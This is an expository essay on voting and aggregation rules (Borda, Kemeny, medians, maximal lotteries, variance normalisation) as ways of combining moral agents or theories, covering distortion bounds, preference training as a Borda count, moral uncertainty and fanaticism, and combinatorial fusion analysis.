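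| Rule | Changes that leave the order alone | Pareto principle | Independence | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Sensitive to intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | Separate zeros, common change of unit | Yes | Yes, if scores do not depend on the other options | No | Yes, within and between agents |
| Normalised mean | Separate zeros and units | Yes | No | No | Only within each agent |
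| Median (odd number of agents) | Same increasing change for all | Yes | Yes, if scores do not depend on the other options | No | No, only to score levels |
| Borda | Any increasing change, separate for each agent | Yes | No | No | Only through the number of options in between |
| Kemeny | Any increasing change, separate for each agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The median satisfies the ordinary Pareto principle but not the strong one. If Loyalty's score for Q rose from 0 to 5 and the other agents' scores stayed the same, Q's median would still be 6.0.

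Kemeny's rule meets the principle for a less obvious reason. Suppose every agent prefers x to y, but an ordering puts y above x. Swapping the two removes one disagreement per agent on that pair. The swap also changes how x and y compare with each option between them, but it adds no disagreements overall, because an agent that prefers x to y agrees with at least as many of the new comparisons as the old ones. The original ordering therefore cannot be the closest to the agents' rankings.

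**Independence.** An option's raw mean depends only on its own scores, so removing a third option cannot reverse the order of two others as long as their scores stay the same. But an agent may score an option differently depending on the alternatives. Suppose a fourth, appalling option is added to the running example, and Loyalty raises its score for P from 8 to 9 because P looks better by comparison. P then overtakes R by 20.8 to 20.0, although no agent has changed which of the two it prefers. A language model that sees all the options in one prompt could easily behave like this. Scoring each option in a separate prompt should reduce the problem.

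With a normalised mean, removing one option can reverse the order of the others even if their raw scores stay the same. With all three options, P beats Q by 2.6 to 2.0 after min-max normalisation. If we remove R, which came last, Q wins by two votes to one, because with only two options both kinds of normalisation reduce the sum to a count of votes.

Kemeny's rule fails independence when majorities form a cycle. For example, if 5 agents rank the options R, P, Q, 4 rank them P, Q, R and 2 rank them Q, R, P, the rule puts R above Q. If we remove P, the rule puts Q first, because six of the eleven agents prefer Q to R.

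Borda can reverse the order of two options even if the list of options stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with 15 agents and four options, z beats x by 37 Borda points to 36. One agent then changes its ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. It still prefers x to z, but x now wins by 37 to 36. An agent could make this change deliberately, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that opportunities for such manipulation are very hard to avoid.

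**Condorcet winners.** In the running example, Q is the Condorcet winner, but the raw mean picks R and both normalised means pick P. The median picks Q, but it doesn't always pick the Condorcet winner. Suppose three agents score x at 10, 2 and 3, and y at 9, 1 and 8. Two of the three prefer x, but the median rule picks y because y's median score is 8 and x's is 3.

Kemeny's rule always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists. If an ordering puts another option first, moving the Condorcet winner to the top corrects more disagreements than it creates, because a majority prefers it to each option it passes.

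**Intensity.** Borda is somewhat sensitive to intensity, since an agent that ranks five options between x and y puts a wider gap between their scores than one that ranks them next to each other. Whether the wider gap is evidence of a stronger preference depends on how those five options came to be on the list.

### When an irrelevant option changes the winner

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five agents rank three colours and the Borda result differs from the majority's preference.

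| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue |
| 3 | blue, red, green |

Red gets 2 points from each of the first two agents and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 2 points from each of those three, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red wins, although three of the five agents rank blue first. If we remove green, which no agent ranks first, blue wins by 3 to 2. Kemeny's rule picks blue in both cases.

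There is a case for red, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider the wrong answer. No agent ranks red last, while two rank blue last. If each agent's true scores were 10, 5 and 0 from first place to last, red would total 35 and blue 30. Green's position would then be informative, because the agents who prefer red to blue would do so by 10 points and those who prefer blue by 5.

Borda treats green as evidence of intensity whether or not it is. Suppose there are k options just like green, and every agent ranks them together. Red then has 5k + 2 points and blue has 3k + 3, so red's lead of 2k − 1 grows from 1 point with one green option to 3 with two and 5 with three, although no agent has learned anything or changed its mind about red and blue. Whoever draws up the list of moral options can therefore influence the result. A language model that generates the options could do so by accident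 if it includes near-duplicates.

### Preference training as a Borda count

The example matters for chatbots because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, the scores learned in standard preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, which draws it towards the Borda winner.

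Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small language model. They used the five agents' rankings to generate 2,048 artificial choices between colours, then trained the model on these choices to name a favourite colour. After standard training, it answered "red" with a probability near 1. When the data contained only red and blue, it answered "blue". The test was deliberately simple, with one prompt and three possible answers. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which may keep it from choosing the Borda winner so consistently.

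Another proposed rule, the maximal lottery, uses the same pairwise margins as Kemeny's rule to give each option a probability of being chosen. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average when we draw one option from each and compare the two by their pairwise margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

The maximal lottery chooses at random when majorities form a cycle. In the profile of eleven agents, R beats P by a margin of 3, P beats Q by 7 and Q beats R by 1. The lottery chooses R with probability 7/11, Q with 3/11 and P with 1/11. With these probabilities, its expected margin against each option is zero. Against R, for example, Q's advantage (3/11 × 1) cancels P's disadvantage (1/11 × 3).

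A training method that approximates maximal lotteries made the small model answer "blue" whether or not the data included green. Given three rankings that form a symmetrical cycle, this method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrary colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Choosing at random is attractive for a chatbot that answers many people, but less so for a single grave decision, which many people would not want to leave to chance.

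### How much can ranks cost?

Failing a condition does not show how bad the resulting choices are. For that, researchers use distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. It assumes that every agent has true scores, or utilities, but that the rule uses only rankings or comparisons. For any one set of utilities, we can compute the ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility of what the rule chooses

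The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always does as well as possible. In the running example, Borda picks Q with a total of 12 while R has 20, so the ratio is 20/12, or about 1.67, if the scores are the true utilities.

Suppose a much worse case, in which three agents rank four options as follows, and each assigns 0.98 to its first choice, 0.01 to its second, 0.006 to its third and 0.004 to its last.

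| Agent | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | B | C |
| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

D wins the Borda count with 6 points against 4 for each other option. It is also the Condorcet winner, because two of the three agents prefer it to each of the others. But its total utility is 0.03, against 0.99 for A, B or C, a ratio of 33. The ratio grows without limit as the agents care less and less about everything except their first choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, report that in the classical setting Borda and every rule that always picks Condorcet winners, including Kemeny's, have infinite distortion.

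The best deterministic rule in that setting is plurality, which picks the option with the most first places. With m options, the winner has at least 1/m of the first places. If each agent's utilities add up to 1, an agent's first choice has utility at least 1/m. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule does better than some constant multiple of m², and for randomized rules the limit is a constant multiple of √m.

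These results are a poor guide to choosing a rule. Gölz and colleagues see the high bounds and odd recommendations as a major drawback of the classical approach. They point out that social choice theorists widely disregard plurality, which ignores everything ranked below first place.

### What errors reveal about intensity

Gölz and colleagues obtain better bounds by assuming that people make random errors when they compare two options. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with the probability

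1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of x − utility of y)))

The number β determines how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0, every choice is a coin toss, and when β is large, people almost always choose the option they value more. At β = 4.6, a person chooses the better option 99% of the time when the difference in utility is 1, but only 61% of the time when it is 0.1.

Errors can reveal how strong a preference is. If people never erred, someone who preferred an option by 0.1 would choose it every time, just like someone who preferred it by 1. When people do err, those with a weak preference sometimes choose the other option, while those with a strong preference rarely do. Across a large population, strong preferences therefore have more influence on the share of comparisons that each option wins.

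Suppose most people prefer x to y by 0.1 and a minority prefers y to x by 1. Mentioning a grant that only some students need would be an example. y has the higher average utility if the minority is larger than about 9%. In a vote without errors, y wins only if more than 50% of people prefer it. In comparisons with β = 4.6, y wins more than half the time once the minority exceeds about 19%. Errors thus remove much of the majority's advantage, but not all of it, because the probability of choosing the preferred option levels off for large differences. Here, a preference ten times as strong shifts that probability away from one half by only about four times as much.

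That flattening also sets a limit on what any rule can achieve. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which every option wins exactly half its comparisons against every other, although one option has a much higher average utility. If each person makes a single comparison, even unlimited data cannot reveal which option it is. The best possible distortion is therefore

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

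which is close to β/2 unless β is small. Maximal lotteries achieve it exactly. Borda's distortion is at most the square of this number, so it grows no faster than a multiple of β². For large β it is at least about β, twice the best possible value.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Borda's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
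| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees improve as agents make more errors because the figures assume unlimited data, so the errors average out and leave only the information about intensity. With perfectly consistent agents, this advantage disappears, and maximal lotteries would choose D in the four-option example, as Borda does.

Standard preference training matches Borda when nothing limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. The distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps the same bound as before in all these cases.

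It is unclear how well this applies to a small panel of moral agents, because it requires a great many comparisons and errors that follow the formula with the same β for everyone. If a language model gives the same answer every time, we cannot infer intensity from its answers in this way. We also cannot infer it if the model's answer depends on which option came first, as often happened in the study by Wasson and colleagues, because this inconsistency need not reflect a weak preference.

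### Can ranks be worse if scores are not comparable?

Distortion is meaningful only if it makes sense to average the agents' true utilities, which a defender of rank rules may deny. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow held in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while the economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we can meaningfully compare and add them. If Arrow was right, the ratio of 1.67 in the running example depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all of Fairness's and Authority's scores by 10 preserves each agent's ranking and the relative gaps in its scores, but changes the totals to 110 for R, 126 for P and 120 for Q. P is now the best option, and the total for Borda's choice, Q, is only about 5% lower.

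Lehtinen raises the opposite objection in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, arguing that if comparisons are legitimate, one of Arrow's conditions is not acceptable as a norm, so the theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy. A rule that fails Arrow's conditions might still produce good choices, judged by average utility.

Whether high distortion is a good reason to avoid ranks depends largely on what the scores measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons of welfare between people are harder to justify if welfare is a private experience than if it consists of objective goods. Similarly, high distortion is a good reason to avoid ranks if the agents represent people whom a decision affects and their scores estimate something like years of life or money lost. If the agents are moral theories that disagree about what makes an action good,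 it is much less obvious that there are true utilities to average.

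## When the agents are moral theories with no common scale

Someone unsure which moral theory is right still has to act, whether or not it makes sense to average the theories' scores. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat this as a voting problem in which each theory is a voter, weighted by the person's credence in it. They average the scores if the theories share a unit, equalise the variances of the theories' scores before averaging if score differences are meaningful only within each theory, and use the Borda count if the theories merely rank the options.

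### Expected choiceworthiness

The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If theory i gives option a the score tᵢ(a) and has credence cᵢ, then

expected choiceworthiness of a = c₁t₁(a) + c₂t₂(a) + … + cₙtₙ(a)

This is the mean of the scores, weighted by credence. Choosing the option with the highest mean follows the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

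MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral doubt should be treated like doubt about facts, partly because people may not know which kind they have. Suppose Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens count. She may be unsure what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or what makes something a person, which is a moral one. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

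The main rival, My Favourite Theory, follows the theory with the highest credence, so it cannot hedge. Suppose Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. One of her options is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third option looks like the responsible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong.

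Hedging in this way requires gaps between scores to be meaningful within each theory and comparable between theories. Kant's ethics may fail the first condition. It treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it is hard to make sense of asking which gap is larger.

Even closely related theories may lack a common unit of value. Utilitarianism counts every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose utilitarian value is the number of years a person lives, prioritarian value is the square root of that number, and a drug gives someone nine more years. For a person who would otherwise die at 16, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit seems to be worth 9 utilitarian ones. For a person who would otherwise die at 64, the gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54,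 so the exchange rate is about 17. Neither theory settles which rate to use.

An exchange rate that looks natural can also have absurd results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, expected choiceworthiness favours the policy unless the credence that average rather than total happiness matters is above 99.99999999%.

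Some philosophers conclude that moral theories can never share a scale. MacAskill and colleagues think they often do, for example when two theories differ only on whether animals have rights. They offer the other two rules for cases where the theories can't be compared in this way.

### Theories that only rank the options

Suppose Julia, a judge, is confident that a murder suspect is innocent but knows that an acquittal today would set off a riot in which several people would die. She could also call for a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

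| Credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Utilitarianism | convict, retrial, acquit |
| 34% | Common-sense morality | retrial, acquit, convict |
| 31% | A duty-based theory | acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Theory favours convicting an innocent man because the theory that ranks conviction first has one percentage point more credence than the next. The Borda count, weighted by credence, gives the retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. MacAskill and colleagues find the retrial intuitively right because every theory ranks it first or second.

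The retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so this case gives no reason to prefer Borda to Kemeny's rule or Copeland's. The argument for preferring Borda to them relies on a condition called Updating Consistency: if someone becomes more confident in a theory, the result should not become worse by that theory's standards. The test case is a military commander with four options, A to D, and five theories.

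| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| 4 | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

One Condorcet method picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. It picks D before the commander hears new arguments for theory 5, and B afterwards. But theory 5 ranks D above B, so the arguments in its favour made the result worse by its own ranking. Every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner can fail in this way, including Kemeny's. The Borda count's choice moves from A, which theory 5 ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

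Other rules that give fixed points for each position pass this test too. Among them, only the Borda count also meets a more debatable condition, that all options tie if the credence is evenly split on every pair. If Loyalty in the running example has half the weight and the other two agents share the rest, the Borda count ties all three options, although a cautious person might choose P, which no agent ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that expected choiceworthiness is neutral about risk, so a rule for rankings should be too. This reply is consistent, but people who reject risk neutrality will not accept it.

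### Giving each theory an equal say

When the gaps between a theory's scores are meaningful, the Borda count discards that information. MacAskill and colleagues instead normalise each theory's scores and then take the credence-weighted mean. They aim to give theories "equal say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the arbitrary scale of its scores.

Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range between its best and worst options. To see the problem, suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose best possible option saves 10 billion lives and whose worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory on which every option is either fine or wrong, and all wrong options are about equally bad. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, a lie is about as bad on the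 absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

Normalising to equal variance reduces this effect. The absolutist theory puts nearly all its options at one end of its range or the other, so its variance is large relative to its range, and normalisation shrinks its scores more.

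MacAskill and colleagues also give two general arguments for equal variance. One treats a theory's scores as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. A theory that scores all options the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. For Loyalty's scores of 10, 8 and 0, that nearest point is (6, 6, 6), and the distance is √(16 + 4 + 36), or about 7.5. For Fairness, the distance is about 0.8. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances require equal variances.

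The other argument is based on voting power. If we are completely uncertain how credence will be divided among the theories, a tiny increase in any theory's credence should improve the expected result by the same amount, as measured by that theory. Again, only equal variance meets this condition.

The case for variance is therefore stronger than an appeal to statistical convention, but it still depends on how one defines influence. The first argument, for example, uses straight-line distance. If one added up the absolute differences instead, equal influence would require a different normalisation.

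### Does the Borda count turn order into quantity?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that the Borda count treats theories that only rank options as if they also measured how much better one option is than another. If Kant's ethics ranks murder, lying and failing to help but gives no size to the gaps between them, a rule that makes those gaps equal adds information that isn't in the theory.

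MacAskill and colleagues deny that Borda scores represent choiceworthiness. They treat the scores only as a device for reaching a decision, and the argument from Updating Consistency does not involve distances. That seems a fair answer when all the theories are rankings. It is less convincing when only some theories have meaningful gaps between options, because MacAskill and colleagues then give the Borda scores the same variance as the real scores and average them together.

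Another objection is that the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicate options. Suppose Sophie can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flicking a switch, which would kill one person, or by pushing a large man onto the track. She can also do nothing. If she has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, flicking the switch wins. But if she can flick it left or right, and these count as separate options, doing nothing wins.

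The proposed remedy is to give each option a size. An option's Borda score then depends on the total size of the options below and above it, and splitting an option also splits its size. If flicking left and flicking right each count for half of the original option, flicking the switch wins again. Tarsney doubts there is a natural way to assign sizes without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He prefers a Condorcet method that may leave several options to choose from. It is easy to treat the two ways of flicking the switch as one option in a case like Sophie's, but combining a language model's partly overlapping answers in this way could be much harder.

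Designers who use the Borda count in a machine also need a standard for judging whether the vote chose well. No single theory can provide it, since by each theory's ranking the result is a mistake whenever a lower-ranked option wins. MacAskill and colleagues judge the result by what a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer. This standard suits a person who is unsure which theory is right. But if the credences represent shares of a population, people who have no doubts may reasonably ask why they should accept it.

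### Plans that every theory counts as worse

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem that appears only when there is more than one possible decision. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and are about to hear an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. You don't know which one it will favour. If it favours theory 1, you will face this choice:

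| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

If the argument favours theory 2, you will face the same choice with the two columns swapped. My Favourite Theory goes up in both cases. So do the Borda count and variance normalisation, because with two options they only compare the credences, 0.6 against 0.4.

At the start, if theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The figures for theory 2 are the same. Anyone who follows these rules is therefore following a plan that both theories rank below always going down, and we can show this without comparing their scales.

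MacAskill and colleagues hold that such cases depend on a separate question, whether a person should look ahead and choose the best sequence of actions. Looking ahead does help here, because if you choose among all four possible plans at the start, both the Borda count and variance normalisation select always going down. But once you hear the argument, the same rules select going up, so you would have to go against them to keep to the plan.

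Another solution is to normalise over the outcomes of both possible choices together. The two theories then have equal variance without any rescaling, and one goes down each time under variance normalisation, but still goes up under the Borda count. This solves the problem for variance normalisation only in the simple case, and Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to normalised scores generally. Avoiding comparisons between theories may therefore make one's choices at different times inconsistent with each other.

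### A parliament of theories

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed in 2021 to replace the formula with an imagined negotiation in a parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the right choice under moral uncertainty is the one the parliament would reach. That choice depends heavily on the parliament's procedure. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option that receives 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

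The running example shows why this encourages compromise. Suppose the three agents have equal credence and every delegate votes for their favourite. R then wins with probability 1/3 and Q with probability 2/3. By Loyalty's scores, this lottery is worth about 3.3, while P is worth 8. By Fairness's and Authority's scores, it is worth about 5.67, while P is worth 5.9. All the delegates would therefore gain by agreeing on P. Each agent compares P with the lottery on its own scale, so the agents don't need a common unit, but the gaps between each agent's own scores must be meaningful.

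Many people would not want to settle a grave decision by lottery. In an earlier version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the delegates negotiate believing that chance will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. A harder problem is that there may be several compromises that every delegate prefers to the lottery. The result then depends on how they bargain, so anyone using the method has to predict the outcome of an imaginary negotiation.

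### Training an agent on two theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an early test of such rules in software. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In this test, the rewards came from two moral theories, and the agents moved around small grids on which a runaway trolley was about to hit X people. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological (duty-based) theory counted only harm the agent caused.

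Nash voting and variance voting are two ways to combine moral theories that have no common scale. In Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the action with the highest credence-weighted vote wins. The learners compete, so they can vote tactically. Variance voting prevents tactical voting by computing each theory's scores directly, normalising them by their variance and adding them up, weighted by credence.

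One test offered a compromise.

| | Push a man onto the track | Switch to a track with two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | -1 | -2 | -X |
| Deontological | -4 | -1 | 0 |

If X is 5, the two theories have the same variance, so with equal credences we can add up the scores. Switching, the compromise, totals -3, and the other options total -5 each. Variance voting chose to switch when the credences were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did, because the theory with the higher credence could put its whole budget behind its favourite option. It occasionally chose to switch when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it usually didn't.

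Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people. Neither theory would ever choose this option, but adding it changed the decision in many cases. The effect is easy to reproduce by hand for a single choice with X = 5 and a utilitarian credence of 0.55.

| | Switch (one person harmed) | Do nothing (five harmed) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
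| Utilitarian score | -1 | -5 | -300 |
| Deontological score | -1 | 0 | -10 |
| Weighted total, first two options only | 0.10 | -0.10 | – |
| Weighted total, all three options | 0.66 | 0.75 | -1.41 |

With two options, the normalised scores are 1 and -1, so switching gets 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and wins. Adding doomsday to the list raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2 to 140, which shrinks the normalised utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing from 2 to 0.03. The deontological gap shrinks only to 0.22, so doing nothing now wins unless the utilitarian credence is at least about 0.89.

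This calculation normalises within one case, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, then divide the theory's values by the square root of that average in every situation. This makes their method sensitive to stakes. Suppose the agent meets the two-option choice with X = 2 half the time and X = 10 otherwise. Normalising within each case would make the switch win whenever the utilitarian credence is above 0.5, whatever X is. Normalising across both cases lowers the threshold to about 0.42 when ten people are at risk and raises it to about 0.86 when two are.

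Normalising across states did not protect Ecoffet and Lehman's agents from the doomsday option, because that option was available throughout the test. Nash voting was immune to it. They expected this kind of trade-off because of Arrow's theorem, and recommended neither system over the other. Their grids were tiny and they wrote the theories' scores by hand, so the results illustrate how the rules behave but are not evidence that a system can act well outside those grids.

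### When a theory with little credence decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness can give too much weight to theories that hardly anyone believes, which is the opposite of My Favourite Theory's weakness. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one person in immediate danger, and there is a 50% chance that the room on the left contains four people.

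| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | -1 | -2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | -10,000 | -1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | -100.99 | -11.98 |

The robot goes right, as deontology requires, despite a credence of 99% in a theory that favours going left. If a theory treats a forbidden act as infinitely bad, any credence in it above zero has this effect. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the calculation then breaks down, because one can have a tiny credence that almost any option is infinitely wrong and another that it is infinitely right. They note that tiny probabilities of an infinitely good heaven cause the same trouble for decisions under uncertainty about facts, and they expect the two problems to have the same solution. They also suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, in which case the Borda count would keep them from dominating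 the decision.

Szabo and colleagues examine two remedies that treat extreme scores as outliers. The trimmed mean sorts the theories by the score they give an option, then removes theories from each end as long as the combined credence removed at that end is no more than a limit k. The weighted median uses only the middle score, with half the credence on either side. The trimmed mean with k = 0.1 and the weighted median both ignore deontology and send the robot left.

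They tested the remedies by mathematical proof rather than experiment. They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever the other theories are, adding some theories with a total credence of at most k can dictate the result. Expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every k above zero. The rule that maximises the lowest score is too, because one sufficiently pessimistic theory can control it. A trimmed mean is safe from theories only up to a combined credence equal to its limit. The weighted median is never fanatical in this sense.

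However, the median ignores every other theory as soon as one has a credence above 0.5, no matter how much is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues therefore think that moderate trimming is probably best. But trimming removes a theory entirely or not at all. With k = 0.1, the robot goes left if the credence in deontology is 0.10 and right if it is 0.11. A small change in an estimate could therefore reverse a decision about people's lives.

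Both remedies also assume that the theories already share a scale. Without one, the factor of thousands between the two rows of the table has no meaning, and variance normalisation would remove it. The robot would then go left by 0.99 to 0.01. Whether normalising is right depends on whether deontology really has more at stake, which Szabo and colleagues believe is possible.

### Credences that depend on the action

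All these rules use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is unrealistic for a machine, because the reliability of a theory's judgement can vary with the situation and the action. A robot with little computing power may predict consequences badly but still apply a simple rule correctly. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply each theory's credence by a reliability factor for each action, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

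In their example, the room to the robot's left contains scarce insulin that could save many lives later, and the room to its right contains one unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism judges both rooms by predicted consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows rules where it has them, and one of its rules is to save the patient. The robot predicts consequences poorly, so judgements based on its predictions have a reliability of 0.1, while the judgement based on the rule has a reliability of 1.

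| | Original credence | Left: score | Left: adjusted credence | Right: score | Right: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories score the left room higher, but the robot goes right. This violates the ordinary, or weak, Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same problem arises for any fusion rule and any method of adjusting credences that meet two conditions. First, if one theory's score for option *a* is higher than another theory's score for option *b*, some set of credences must make option *a* win. Second, the context must be able to produce any set of credences. Expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition, and multiplying by reliability factors meets the second.

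Szabo and Modgil compare the result with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women did better than men department by department but worse overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the right room wins because most of its weight falls on the theory that gives both rooms high scores. They conclude that the violation is not a defect, and that fusion rules that ignore context are too limited.

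The comparison is helpful, but admission rates have a fixed zero and moral scores may not. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0, with the same gap as before, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. With fixed credences, such a shift could never change the order of the options. Expected choiceworthiness already required the theories to share a common unit, and adjusting for context by letting credences vary between actions requires a common zero as well.

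## Weighting agents by how differently they score

Combinatorial fusion analysis (CFA), developed by the computer scientist D. Frank Hsu and co-workers, combines every possible group of agents by both scores and ranks, so there is no need to choose between the two in advance. It can also weight each agent by how differently it spreads its scores compared with the other agents, which requires neither credences nor known right answers.

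### Every subset, four ways

Five agents form 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and 1 group of five, which makes 26 subsets of two or more. In general, t agents form 2ᵗ − 1 − t such subsets. CFA combines each subset in four ways.

| | Equal weights | Weights based on diversity strength |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Average score | Weighted score |
| Ranks | Average rank | Weighted rank |

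With five agents, this produces 26 × 4 = 104 fused orderings. *Diversity-Aware Ensemble of Quantum-Classical Models via Combinatorial Fusion* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also weights the systems by accuracy, which raises the total to 156. Ten agents combined in four ways would produce 4,052 orderings. Wu and colleagues recommend four to six agents, if they are fairly accurate and diverse, because each further agent tends to add less.

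### Cognitive diversity and diversity strength

CFA first rescales each agent's scores to the range from 0 to 1 and lists them from first place to last, which gives the agent's rank-score function f. The cognitive diversity of agents A and B is the distance between their functions. With n options, it is

CD(A, B) = √( [ (f_A(1) − f_B(1))² + … + (f_A(n) − f_B(n))² ] / n )

An agent's diversity strength, DS, is its average cognitive diversity from all the other agents. (In their earlier paper on moral agents, Wu and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n. This makes every distance larger by the same factor, so it does not affect the weights.)

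In the running example, Loyalty's function is 1, 0.8, 0, while Fairness and Authority share the function 1, 0.9, 0. The distance between Loyalty and each of the others is therefore √(0.1² / 3), or about 0.058, and the distance between Fairness and Authority is 0. Loyalty's diversity strength is 0.058, and the other two have 0.029 each. If the weights are proportional to diversity strength, Loyalty gets 50% and the others get 25% each.

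Fairness and Authority gave identical scores and now count as one agent between them, which seems a sensible way to handle duplicates. But the weights depend only on the ratios between diversity strengths, so a tiny difference has the same effect as a large one. If Loyalty had scored P at 8.99 instead of 8, its function would be almost identical to the others', but it would get half the weight. At exactly 9, all three functions would be the same, so every diversity strength would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Equal weights would then be the obvious choice, so Loyalty's weight would drop suddenly from a half to a third.

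### Disagreement that cognitive diversity misses

Suppose one agent scores three options 1, 0.5 and 0, and another scores the same options 0, 0.5 and 1. They disagree about every pair of options. But both have the rank-score function 1, 0.5, 0, so their cognitive diversity is zero.

Two agents can rank options in the same order and still have high cognitive diversity. If one scores three options 1, 0.9 and 0 and the other scores them 1, 0.1 and 0, the distance is √(0.8² / 3), or about 0.46. The largest possible distance for three options is about 0.58, because rescaling fixes the top score at 1 and the bottom score at 0, so only the middle score can differ. With two options, both scores are fixed, so cognitive diversity is always zero among agents that have a preference.

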